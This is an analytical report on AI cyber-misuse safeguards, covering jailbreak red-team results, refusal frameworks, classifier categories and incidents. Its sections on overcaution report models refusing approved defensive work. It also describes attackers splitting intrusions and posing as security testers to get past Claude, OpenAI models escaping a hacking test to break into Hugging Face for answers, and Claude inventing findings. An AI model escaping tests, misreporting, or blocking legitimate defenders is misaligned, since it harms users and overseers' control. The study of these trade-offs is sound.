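| Claude with classifiers | February 2025 | 339 participants in a public challenge | One week; hours not published | Same | One universal jailbreak |
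| Unnamed model | By late 2025 | AISI | About 10 minutes | Not named | Broken with a known public attack |
| Unnamed model, released six months later | By late 2025 | AISI | Over 7 hours | Not named | Broken |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | AISI | 6 hours | Cyber | Universal jailbreak; final fix unverified |
| Claude Fable 5 | Before launch in June 2026 | AISI | Hours for single questions, days for several steps | Cyber | Partial jailbreak, unreliable on long tasks |
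| Claude Fable 5 | By 12 June 2026 | Governments, private organisations and Anthropic | Thousands of hours in total | Mainly cyber | No universal jailbreak |
| GPT-5.6 | By July 2026 | AISI, with inside information | Often hours | Cyber | Universal jailbreaks in every round |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | FAR.AI | About $58 per universal jailbreak | Five areas, including cyber | 448 universal jailbreaks |
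| Gemini 3.1 Pro | July 2026 | FAR.AI | About $278 per universal jailbreak | Same | 249 universal jailbreaks |
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | FAR.AI | About $14,200 per model | Same | No universal jailbreak |
| GPT-6 Astra | By September 2026 | Four private organisations | Hours not published | Includes cyber | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |
| GPT-6 Astra | By September 2026 | OpenAI | At least 200,000 GPU-hours | Cyber and biological | New jailbreaks, some giving exploit help; mitigations added |

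### What an hour count measures

The hours in this table measure different things. AISI's six hours for GPT-5.5 is the time one expert team took to succeed. Anthropic's 3,000 hours is the combined time of 183 people who failed, or about 16 hours each. If a jailbreak takes one expert 40 hours of continuous work, people who each give up after 16 hours may never find it, however many hours they spend in total.

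A failed search also limits the risk less than its size suggests. Suppose that testers of a certain skill find universal jailbreaks at random, at an average rate of *r* per hour. The chance that they find none in *T* hours is then e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. A 3,000-hour search that finds none therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, 25 such people working full time would find about one universal jailbreak a week on average.

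The time needed to find a jailbreak depends on the attacker's skill, perhaps enormously. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprint from The New York Times, describes AISI as an institute of roughly 100 people from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, with £360 million of government money. The hours AISI needs to find a jailbreak are a reasonable guide to what a capable state could do, but less so for a fraudster with a laptop. The fraudster might never find one alone, but could copy a technique that someone else posts online and use it until the developer blocks it.

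The result also depends on when testing stops. A bounty closes on a fixed date, and a team with a launch deadline may run out of time. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI fixed everything that four private organisations had found in it. A developer that does this can truthfully report no unresolved findings from those testers at launch, even if another tester would soon find a new jailbreak. AISI's repeated success against successive repairs is more informative because it shows that there were still jailbreaks to find after earlier ones had been fixed.

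Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric", but it is good enough to separate ten minutes from seven hours. It can't establish that a model is unbreakable, because an unsuccessful test shows only that these testers didn't break the model in the time they had. Nobody has publicly shown a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, a better record than that of GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6.

### A hundred tries at one per cent

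Developers often report the share of attacks that a safeguard blocks, and this figure can sound more reassuring than it should. If a safeguard blocks each try 99% of the time and the tries are independent, it blocks 100 in a row with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. At least one of the 100 therefore succeeds with probability

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

After 500 tries, the attacker's chance of at least one successful jailbreak is above 99%. A safeguard that blocks 99.9% of tries only delays this, since the attacker still has a 63% chance of success within 1,000 tries.

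Real tests show the same pattern of rare successes adding up. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that AISI's tests of 22 anonymised models involved 1.8 million attempts and produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. Every model proved vulnerable, even though only about 3.4% of attempts succeeded if each behaviour came from a separate attempt. One of OpenAI's tests of Astra now accounts for repetition by giving an attacker *n* attempts and counting the model as robust only if it resists all of them.

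Real attempts are not independent, so the true probability can be higher or lower than 63%. It can be far lower for somebody who sends the same bad prompt 100 times, since they will probably get 100 refusals. A skilled attacker learns from each refusal, which makes later tries more likely to succeed than earlier ones.

A single successful jailbreak may also be of little use to an attacker. OpenAI argues that serious cyber misuse takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that the effort required grows exponentially if each turn needs a new jailbreak. That is true if one block ends the whole attempt. An attacker with a 90% chance of getting through each turn would then have about a 0.5% chance (0.9^50) of completing 50 turns, compared with about 95% for an attacker with a universal jailbreak that works on 99.9% of turns. But if the attacker can retry a blocked turn, the number of tries needed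 grows only in proportion to the number of turns.

Suppose the developer closes an account after five blocked requests. Each account gives the attacker about a 5% chance of one success, and the 100 tries in the first example require 20 accounts. The ban hardly matters if a new account takes a minute to open, but it matters much more if every account needs a different verified identity or payment card.

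Monitoring that recognises the person behind the accounts is more effective. Suppose each blocked try carries a 10% chance that investigators identify the attacker and shut them out for good. On any try, the attacker succeeds with probability 0.01 and gets caught with probability 0.99 × 0.10, or 0.099. The chance of ever succeeding is then

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.099) ≈ 9%

however many tries the attacker had planned. If investigators catch the attacker after only 2% of blocked tries, the chance rises to about 34%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the same classifier can protect one service well and another badly.

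The developer can also make each later attempt harder. OpenAI applies a stricter boundary to accounts it assesses as higher risk, so Astra refuses most of the dual-use work it would normally do. It may also restrict, suspend or ban those accounts. Retraining the classifier on blocked attempts can make the attacker's progress useless.

All of this depends on detecting misuse. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's real-time monitoring for GPT-5.6 caught 80.6% of the cyber cases. When the monitoring misses a request, the attacker gets an answer, and the request doesn't count toward closing the account.

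## Whether defensive requests can be told apart from offensive ones

Even a classifier that nobody could trick would still have to block the right requests. That is difficult in security because, as OpenAI puts it, defensive and offensive workflows "often rely on the same underlying knowledge and techniques". A developer can estimate from a single request how useful the answer would be to attackers and to defenders, but usually can't tell which of them is asking.

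### Why finding and fixing overlap

In the invoice shop, the programmer had to find the missing check before adding it, and the patch then revealed the flaw to attackers. A model asked only to fix the code also has to work out most of what an attacker needs, even if its answer is a single corrected line.

Models can also use past repairs to find flaws. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) describes how the February 2026 Claude Opus model searched GhostScript, a program that processes documents. The model found nothing by feeding the program random data (fuzzing) or by analysing the code directly. It then went through the project's record of past changes, found a flaw, and checked whether a similar one existed elsewhere in the code. Because programmers often repeat a mistake, maintainers need that last check, and attackers would run it too.

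Defenders also build demonstrations of flaws. A scan of a large program can produce more warnings than a team can handle, many of them mistaken or trivial. A working demonstration proves that a flaw is real and helps the team decide what to repair first. Anthropic reports that in the GhostScript case, Claude confirmed its analysis by building a file that crashes the program.

A file that crashes a program is usually not enough for an attack. Turning the crash into control of the machine is much harder, and Mythos 5 stood out at this step in the Firefox test. A developer could therefore allow demonstrations that only crash a program and block anything that goes further. But this rule fails for flaws like the one in the invoice shop, where the script that tests for the flaw is also the attack.

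Anthropic notes that, despite the overlap, security professionals have long considered finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly good for defenders on balance, and that the US government agrees. Disclosure has this benefit as long as someone installs the patch.

### Whether defenders need to attack

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that defenders need offensive skills as well as the skills both sides share. They base their argument on the economics of crime. Tailored break-ins used to take skilled people so long that criminals reserved them for valuable targets and used generic tools on everyone else. An AI agent, a model that plans and carries out tasks with software tools, can attempt such break-ins on thousands of small targets at little extra cost, so the attacker profits even if most attempts fail.

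A vulnerability scan shows defenders where their systems have flaws, but not which ones an attacker would use or how. Zhuo and colleagues argue that defenders can predict this only with agents that carry out whole attacks on the defenders' own systems, as human penetration testers already do. They propose that developers grade each agent by its measured skill, confine it to isolated replicas of real networks and log everything it does. Developers would then use the results to train separate agents that only detect, diagnose and repair flaws, and release only those to the public.

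Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that good data on real attacks is scarce and that keeping the finished agents out of criminals' hands would be harder than training them. They doubt that a model's own refusals would be enough and suggest controlling access instead. They also think it would be unwise to count on attackers avoiding unreliable AI tools or on AI progress stalling. Progress has not stalled since. The best CyberGym score in their paper was 28.9%, about a third of what Mythos 5 scored four months later.

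The paper makes a good case for giving some defenders offensive tools under supervision, but this is a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. A developer could accept the argument and still block exploit-writing for everyone else, as Anthropic does by offering both Mythos and Fable. The plan to release purely defensive agents also faces the original problem of separating defense from offense, because an agent that diagnoses and repairs flaws has to be able to find them.

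### Four versions of one request

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose judging a request by its technical content and ignoring what the user says it is for. Most of them work at Irregular, an AI security company, and the UK's AISI paid for part of the research. To show how content changes the decision, they imagine a user who gives a model some private code and asks it to do one of the following:

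1. Check the code for syntax errors and unused imports, which are typing mistakes and leftover references to other code.
2. Scan the code for the ten kinds of vulnerability on a standard industry list.
3. Scan the code and write an exploit for any vulnerability found.
4. Scan the code, write the exploits, find vulnerable systems on the internet and run the exploits against them.

Linder and colleagues say that checking syntax contributes nothing to an attack. Scanning for flaws contributes minimally, because an attacker would still have to work out how to use them. Writing exploits contributes meaningfully, because it is the main technical work, and a model that also finds and attacks the targets automates nearly the whole attack. Almost everyone would allow the syntax check and refuse to attack strangers' systems. The argument over safeguards is about scanning and exploit-writing, which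 penetration testers and thieves both need.

Besides the contribution to an attack, the framework has four other dimensions. Offensive risk is the harm the attack could do, including how far it could spread and how easily victims could recover. Technical complexity is the expertise the answer demonstrates. Defensive benefit is how much the answer could improve someone's security, and expected frequency is how often legitimate users make such a request.

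Contribution, risk and complexity together indicate how much an attacker gains, while benefit and frequency indicate how much defenders gain. Complexity also affects defenders' gain, because a difficult answer is most valuable to those who could not have worked it out themselves. Linder and colleagues add up the defensive value over all users but judge the offensive value one answer at a time, because a few capable attackers do most of the harm.

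The framework's rating for "read this code and fix its flaws", roughly what Amazon's researchers asked of Fable 5, depends on the code. Linder and colleagues rate a scan for common flaws as a minimal contribution, and they consider requests to scan code and submit repairs quite common among defenders. The benefit is probably significant, because the repairs would protect against several kinds of attack. But the risk and complexity vary. Both are low for the invoice shop, whereas a flaw in a web browser might expose millions of people and take an expert to find. The request could be worded identically in both cases, so a classifier can't rate it without examining the code.

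Linder and colleagues sketch three policies for turning ratings into decisions, without recommending any of them. Suppose the user also wants exploits for the flaws, and experts rate the request as medium in risk, significant in benefit, quite common, and requiring several years' experience. The two policies that use all five dimensions would allow it. The strictest policy, which uses only risk and benefit, would refuse it, and Linder and colleagues say this policy would certainly block too much. If the benefit were only moderate and the request uncommon, only the most permissive policy would allow it. The framework helps developers state their tradeoffs, but they still have to decide how much risk to accept.

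Judging content in this detail can separate requests that a list of forbidden topics would treat alike. For example, standard catalogues of attack techniques use the same heading for making a program start automatically on a Windows computer and on a Cisco network device. The experts rated a request for help with the Windows technique as low in risk and quite common, because many ordinary applications start this way. They rated the Cisco request as riskier, rarer and much more technical.

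It is unclear how well this would work in a real product. Experts rated the prompts by hand, and Linder and colleagues leave open how to automate this. The experts sometimes disagreed about how much skill a task needed, and their estimates of frequency depended on where they had worked. The paper also doesn't measure how many attackers or defenders any of the policies would stop.

### Anthropic's four categories

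In July 2026 Anthropic published the categories it trains Fable 5's classifiers to distinguish. These categories show how one developer has made these trade-offs.

| Category | Anthropic's reasoning | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Helps attackers far more than defenders, or could do extreme harm | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading antivirus software, writing or debugging malware | Block everything |
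| High-risk dual use | Part of professional security work, but with high potential for harm | Penetration testing, exploit development, moving through a network after a break-in, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until access controls improve |
| Low-risk dual use | Used more for defence than for offence | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
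| Benign use | Little or no chance of abuse | Secure coding, repairing simple or already identified flaws, debugging, analysing logs | Allow, with occasional blocks in error |

These categories don't separate defenders from attackers. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading security software, and says it blocks them because they are so harmful and so common in real attacks. Some distinctions are also narrow. Taking malware apart to see how it works is classed as benign, but modifying or debugging it is prohibited. An analyst who has to alter a sample before it will run in a laboratory seems to need to do both.

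The request "Read this code and fix its flaws" could fall into three of the four categories. It is benign if the flaws are simple, low-risk dual use if they take effort to find but other tools could find them, and high-risk dual use if only Fable 5 could find them. The classifier should block the request in the last case. The user can't know which category applies until the model has read the code.

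### Flaws that only one model can find

Anthropic calls the blocked kind of search "high-uplift vulnerability finding". The principle is sensible, since there is little point in denying defenders something that attackers can easily get elsewhere, but it is hard for a classifier to apply. Anthropic checked whether other models could find the flaws in Amazon's report by running those models on the same tasks. A classifier has to decide during the conversation, so it can only estimate what other models would have found.

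Anthropic says it aims to block searches for very complex vulnerabilities that usually only top human experts can identify. A vulnerability's complexity is easier to judge than a user's intent, but vulnerabilities that are hard for people to find are not always hard for other models to find.

Anthropic's own products soon undermined the distinction. On 24 July it released Claude Opus 5 to the public. Quartz (2026) reports that in the company's tests on OSS-Fuzz, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time and Mythos 5 found them 80% of the time. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that anyone could use Opus 5 to search source code for vulnerabilities. Unless the two models find very different flaws, Fable 5 could now find little in source code that no other public model could. In September Anthropic allowed the same searches on Fable 5.1.

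Comparing a model with whatever else is available has a weakness, because each new release makes it easier to justify looser rules for the next model, even when the same company makes both. The comparison can show that blocking a skill has become pointless, but not whether a developer should have made that skill widely available in the first place.

For Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic based the rule on the form of the code instead. Opus 5 can search for bugs in source code, which programmers write, but not in compiled binaries, the machine-readable versions that most customers receive. Anthropic says searching binaries is more often offensive. It allows source code searches because finding bugs there is "a core part of the secure software development lifecycle", as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 5*.

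A classifier can apply this rule much more easily, since it can usually tell source code from a binary and doesn't need information about what other models can do. The rule is still only a rough guide to whether the person asking is an attacker or a defender. Attackers can read open-source code as easily as its maintainers can. A hospital checking an old medical device may have only the binary, because the manufacturer never shared the source code or has gone out of business.

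The change probably affects many users. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic expected about 85% fewer interventions on Opus 5 than on Fable 5. If the source-code rule accounts for most of that difference, most of the requests Fable 5 blocked came from people looking for flaws in source code.

### Purpose, content and context

A developer can judge a request by the user's stated purpose, by its technical content, or by its context, such as earlier requests and the system the model is working on.

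Stated purpose is the easiest of these to fake. Linder and colleagues asked three unnamed leading models to search cloud storage for files that appeared to contain passwords or keys, download them, and delete the previous day's activity logs. They gave each model two versions of the request, with different introductions. All three models refused the version that seems to have stated a malicious purpose openly and complied with the version that gave no purpose.

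The request to search everywhere for passwords and then delete the logs should have raised suspicion however it was introduced. The researchers' experts judged that it carried out core steps in stealing credentials and that few defenders would do both. The same three models refused to help a user collect data from websites that try to keep bots out. Anthropic's policy prohibits tampering with logs but leaves web scraping outside its cyber classifiers. A safeguard that makes this mistake stops only attackers who reveal their intent, though a single pair of prompts can't show how often models make it, and the paper predates the classifiers on Fable 5.

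A request's stated purpose is still worth considering when it is malicious. People who say they want to rob a company may well mean it, and refusing them does almost no harm to defenders. But anyone can claim a good purpose, so a developer can reasonably count a malicious purpose against a request without counting a good one in its favour. This disadvantages honest penetration testers, because explaining their work truthfully doesn't make their requests more likely to be accepted.

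The content of a request is harder to fake, since an attacker who wants an exploit eventually has to ask for one or for its parts. But a content-based policy gives the same request the same rating whether it comes from a security tester or an attacker, so developers have to decide whether it is better to answer everyone who makes that request or to refuse them all.

Context can sometimes help tell defensive requests from offensive ones. A request to test a login page is much less worrying if the page is a copy on the user's own computer than if it belongs to a bank. But an attacker can fake some of this context, for instance by describing a real target as a test system. Developers also have to store and examine customers' conversations to use context well. Even then, the evidence may arrive late, as it did when Anthropic ran Fable 5's classifiers on ExploitBench. A verified identity is harder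 to fake than most other context, but it has its own problems, which a later section covers.

### Attacks made of harmless-looking requests

An attacker who splits a job into small requests, as in the earlier ransomware example, can get past even a safeguard that judges each request accurately. Suppose a developer could measure how much of an attack each answer completes, and blocked any answer that completed more than a quarter. The attacker could split the job into ten requests that each complete a tenth. The developer could lower the limit to a twentieth, but would then block many administrators, who list files, test logins and query databases every day. The attacker could also divide the job further to get under the new limit.

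Dividing an attack into smaller tasks used to take a person who understood all of it, but attackers can now automate much of this work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attacks, says only that the group is likely linked to China. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

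The group built a system around Claude that divided each intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of the model, which lacked the information that would have revealed the wider attack. Anthropic says each task looked legitimate by itself. It estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

Linder and colleagues cite the campaign as evidence that judging requests one at a time is not enough, but it also shows the risk of relying too much on stated purpose. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were carrying out defensive tests, and Anthropic says this role-play was the key to getting its help. Without that story, some tasks would have looked suspicious, such as trying stolen passwords on other systems and creating a hidden account for later use. Under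 the categories Anthropic published ten months later, these tasks are at least high-risk dual use, so Fable 5's classifiers should block them whatever the user claims. Splitting an attack into separate requests would help attackers more with tasks such as mapping publicly accessible systems, which still look fairly innocent on their own.

Anthropic eventually detected the attack because it went on for so long. At its peak, the campaign made several requests per second, far faster than a person could. Together with the targets and the sequence of tasks, speed can reveal an attack, but it is not proof by itself because legitimate security tests can also run automatically. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it identified them, but this was too late to prevent every break-in.

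Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic, and the account could serve the company's interests by advertising its model's abilities. However, Anthropic also describes a failure of its own safeguards and reports that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, which made the attackers' work harder.

Anthropic says it improved its cyber classifiers after the campaign and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Linder and colleagues expect that examining sequences of requests would catch more of the attacks split across several requests, though not all of them. But a developer still can't see requests that the attacker sends to another company's model or to an open-weight model on the attacker's own computer.

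### Removing the skill instead

If requests are so hard to separate, a developer could instead try to make a model that lacks dangerous skills, for example by leaving attack code out of its training data. Zhuo and colleagues argue that omitting attack code would not work, because a model can devise many attacks by reasoning about how a system behaves, and an agent can look up whatever it doesn't know. They didn't test this, but Anthropic's experience with several models is consistent with it.

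According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks. The model, which Anthropic judged too dangerous to release in April, got its hacking skills from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Anthropic gives a similar explanation for the more limited cyber skills of Claude Sonnet 5. This makes sense because a model that can tell when code does something its programmer didn't intend can find bugs, and some bugs are vulnerabilities.

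Anthropic has also tried to suppress these skills directly. ITPro quotes the company as saying it experimented during Opus 4.7's training with ways to "differentially reduce" cyber capabilities. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by thezvi, describes the resulting model as more capable than Opus 4.6 overall but similar in cyber skills. The attempt may have partly worked, holding cyber skills steady while others improved, but we can't be sure without a version of Opus 4.7 trained without these methods.

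Anthropic did not train Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks, and although it almost matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws, it was much worse at exploiting them. In one set of challenges, it produced 4 working exploits to Mythos 5's 13, according to Quartz. If leaving out cyber training limits exploitation more than discovery, a developer could give the public a model that is more useful for defence than for attack. But Mythos Preview became very good at hacking without such training, so any gap may close as models improve. Opus 5 may also be worse at exploitation simply because it is less capable overall.

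Removing a model's cyber skills completely would be a poor solution even if it worked. A model that couldn't recognise the missing check in the invoice shop couldn't repair it, and might make the same mistake when writing new code. Removal would also affect every user equally. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by lifting Fable 5's filters for defenders it trusts, but it couldn't give them a skill the underlying model lacked.

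## What blocked requests cost defenders

Because defensive and offensive requests look alike, a safeguard strict enough to stop most attackers will also block some defenders. The harm depends on how often this happens, how urgent the work is and what alternatives the defender has. Researchers have measured how often models from 2024 refused, and an emergency in July 2026 showed how a block can affect urgent work. Nobody has published an estimate of the total harm.

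### Refusals in a student competition

The most detailed measurements come from *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers. The paper analyses 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. It counts every refusal as a mistake because the organisers had approved the exercise.

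Among three models from 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the prompts, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. The rates also varied with what the students asked and how they worded it.

| Prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All prompts | 12.2% |
| With a security-sensitive word, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such a word | 11.2% |
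| With a statement of authorisation, such as "blue team" | 21.8% |
| Without such a statement | 11.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The figure for system hardening is the most surprising, because few security tasks are as purely defensive. Hardening means changing a system's settings to make it harder to attack.

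Sensitive words explain fewer refusals than the table suggests. Campbell and colleagues looked for 11 such words, and the published rates imply that only about 120 prompts contained one. Those prompts account for roughly 36 of the 291 refusals. They also tried to predict which prompts would be refused, and scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on sensitive words and statements of authorisation scored 0.572, while those based on a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.827. The models seem to have reacted to the subject of a request, so a defender could not expect to get an answer just by avoiding the word "exploit".

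Students who said they had permission got more refusals. When Campbell and colleagues had these prompts rewritten without the claim, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They suggest the models had learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks. If so, the models treated an unverified claim as a reason to refuse honest users, when they could have ignored it.

This finding is based on few prompts. The rates imply that only about 120 stated any authorisation, so the rewriting removed about ten refusals. Some of those might have disappeared anyway, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on a second try, and the paper gives no results for resending the original prompts. The highest rate it reports, 50% for prompts with both a sensitive word and a claim of permission, seems to come from about ten prompts.

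Not every refusal was clearly a mistake. In the paper's example of a rewritten prompt, a student wanted a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. Anthropic's July 2026 categories put that technique, known as password spraying, under high-risk dual use, which Fable 5 is meant to block. The request was legitimate because it was for a competition, but the model had no way to verify that.

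The overall refusal rate is probably an overestimate. A program searched the answers for phrases typical of refusals, including "could be used for", which a helpful answer might easily contain. When three of the researchers read 200 answers, they judged 35% to be refusals, while the program had flagged 50% of them. If the program overcounted by the same proportion throughout, the true overall rate would be about 8.5%. Campbell and colleagues call their rates upper bounds.

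Each conversation also consisted of a single prompt, so the study can't show how many students got what they needed by asking again. The methods section mentions comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score, which would come closest to measuring harm, but the paper reports no result.

### Measurements on 2026 models

The Scale AI study provides little evidence of how often current models block defenders. It measured refusals in models' replies, but much of the blocking on Fable 5 comes from separate classifiers.

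*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Fable 5 performed when outside testers ran it on standard tests. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, reported that it refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Fable 5 also refused about 35% of the long tasks that make up Agents' Last Exam, and the system labelled some science questions as "cybersecurity or biology". These figures show that the launch classifiers blocked far more than attacks. But they are a poor guide to how often a security engineer's requests would be blocked, because benchmark writers choose difficult questions and much defensive work is routine.

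The second test also revealed a problem that refusal rates don't measure. When the classifiers were triggered, the system switched to Claude Opus 4.8 in the middle of the task and recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. A person in a chat window can see a notice and try something else, but a company that runs the model inside an automated process might not notice that a weaker model had finished the job unless someone checked the log. Campbell and colleagues similarly worry that automated defenders, which can't rephrase a request as a person would, might report a system as repaired when the model had refused to repair it.

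Anthropic has published mostly relative figures, such as the 60% drop in cybersecurity blocks from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2. That drop could mean that the share of a defender's requests that were blocked fell from 10% to 4%, or from 50% to 20%.

### The investigation that hosted models blocked

In July 2026, an intruder spent about four days in the systems of Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the attack to a malicious dataset that ran code on one of its machines. Over a weekend, the intruder collected passwords and keys and moved into several internal clusters. The company's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort real warnings from noise, detected the intrusion.

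The intruder had left more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's team wanted a model to reconstruct the timeline, work out which credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. It first tried leading hosted models, which run on their providers' computers. The requests included real attack commands and code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The team says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

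That comparison gives a rough idea of how much time a block can take from defenders. If the team had had no other model, it might have gone days without knowing which stolen keys still worked. In fact, it lost the time it spent on failed requests and on switching models, but the disclosure doesn't give a figure for that. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, says the refusals delayed the response and calls such delays a "safety penalty".

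The case also qualifies the Scale AI results, in which log analysis was the only task that met no refusals. A student can ask how to search a log in harmless words, but an investigator has to paste in what the attacker wrote. The investigator's request therefore contains a real attack and looks more suspicious, even though the investigator needs the help more.

The automated filter's mistake is unsurprising, because specialists with more information also had trouble with this material. Rob T. Lee, former chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organization, co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident. He reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because the team could not tell leftover test code from real rootkits (malware that hides deep inside a system).

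The refusals would have been a mistake under Anthropic's published rules, which class incident response, log analysis and malware reverse engineering as benign. But it is unclear whose models refused, because Hugging Face did not name the providers. Platformer, a technology newsletter, names OpenAI and Anthropic, while *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) mentions a single unnamed model from a leading American company.

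On 21 July OpenAI announced that the intruder had been its own models, which had escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers. OpenAI later said that the models had been "operating under reduced safeguards", so the developer had relaxed the attacker's restrictions while the defender's were still in force. The incident is weak evidence about ordinary criminals, who don't get a leading model whose developer has lowered its safeguards. It also doesn't show whether criminals can get the same help elsewhere.

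Hugging Face wrote in its disclosure that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, went further, saying on X that defenders everywhere need more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones. He told Forlini that during an incident a company can't have its tools refusing to examine malicious code or getting its account flagged. Delangue's business depends on open models, but the risk to accounts is real, because providers catch attackers by monitoring for this kind of material.

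David Sacks, who in June had defended the order against Fable 5, now wrote that the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security". He saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do. According to Platformer, the Trump administration had forced OpenAI and Anthropic to limit their models' cyber abilities as a condition of release. If that is right, some of the limits Hugging Face ran into came from government policy.

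### What the providers changed

On the day OpenAI admitted responsibility, it said it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. Anthropic did not immediately answer when reporters asked whether safeguards were hindering security work.

On 10 August, OpenAI opened a new level of access called Daybreak Blue to approved defenders. The Indian Express article *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6-Cyber, expands Daybreak initiative with 2 new tiers* reports that it removes the GPT-5.6 Sol guardrails that could block legitimate defensive work. It covers incident response and malware analysis, both of which Hugging Face had needed. But nine days later, Maundrill (2026), in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, reported that OpenAI was strengthening the safeguards around its most advanced models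 because of their growing cyber capabilities.

Anthropic announced its own changes on 21 August, without mentioning Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service that lets business customers have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but doesn't let them give it other instructions. The company reasons that a malicious user can do much less with a finished patch than with a model they can instruct. It also promised to block fewer requests to its Opus and Sonnet models from security teams it has verified.

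This arrangement suits work that a developer can define in advance, such as scanning a company's own code, but an investigator usually can't predict the next question. Anthropic says it is working with security firms to build Mythos 5 into tools that defenders already use, including some for incident response, but in August that work was at an early stage.

The same problem recurred in October, when intruders attacked the company behind OpenCode, an open-source coding assistant, for 48 hours straight. They obtained some customers' access keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google services. Dax Raad, one of OpenCode's creators, said that leading models helped with the investigation at first and then "started refusing", according to *해킹 방어 돕던 AI, 악성코드 조사 들어가자 "협조 못해"*, a story by the South Korean broadcaster SBS News based on Axios' reporting. The blocks began when the team had to handle code that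 might be malicious. OpenCode later gained access to Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI admitted both companies to its programme only after their requests had been refused during an attack. A defender who has never had a serious incident may not know that such a programme exists, or may see no reason to apply. Lee advises security teams to test a capable open-weight model before they need one, rather than rely on an exception process as their fallback.

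### Why most blocked requests are innocent

Emergencies like these are rare, but most requests blocked in ordinary use are also legitimate because attackers are few, as the earlier example of two thresholds showed. A more accurate classifier lowers that share, but less than one might expect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer receives 1,000,000 security requests, 1,000 of them malicious. Its classifier blocks 99% of the malicious requests and 5% of the rest, either by mistake or as a deliberate safety margin.

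It then blocks 990 malicious requests and 49,950 legitimate ones, so only about 2% of the blocked requests (990 ÷ 50,940) are malicious. The table shows what happens if the developer improves the classifier to block fewer legitimate requests and just as many malicious ones.

| Legitimate requests blocked | Number blocked by mistake or margin | Total blocked | Malicious share of blocked requests | Malicious requests missed |
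|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,950 | 50,940 | About 2% | 10 |
| 1% | 9,990 | 10,980 | About 9% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 1,989 | About 50% | 10 |

Even when a classifier wrongly blocks just one legitimate request in 1,000, only half of the requests it blocks are malicious. That share depends on what proportion of all requests are malicious, and no developer has published that figure for security requests. If it were one in 100, about 17% of the requests blocked by the first classifier would be malicious.

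Low block rates also add up for people who use a model all day. If each request independently has a 5% chance of being blocked, a defender who sends 50 requests has a 92% chance of at least one block. At a 1% block rate, the chance is still about 39%. A single block can interrupt a long task, because the defender needs every step to work.

In practice, blocks fall unevenly across users. A programmer who never touches malware may go months without one, while a malware analyst may be blocked every hour. The average block rate over all users, or even over all security requests, can look small while a few professions find the model almost unusable.

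### One missed attack against many blocked defenders

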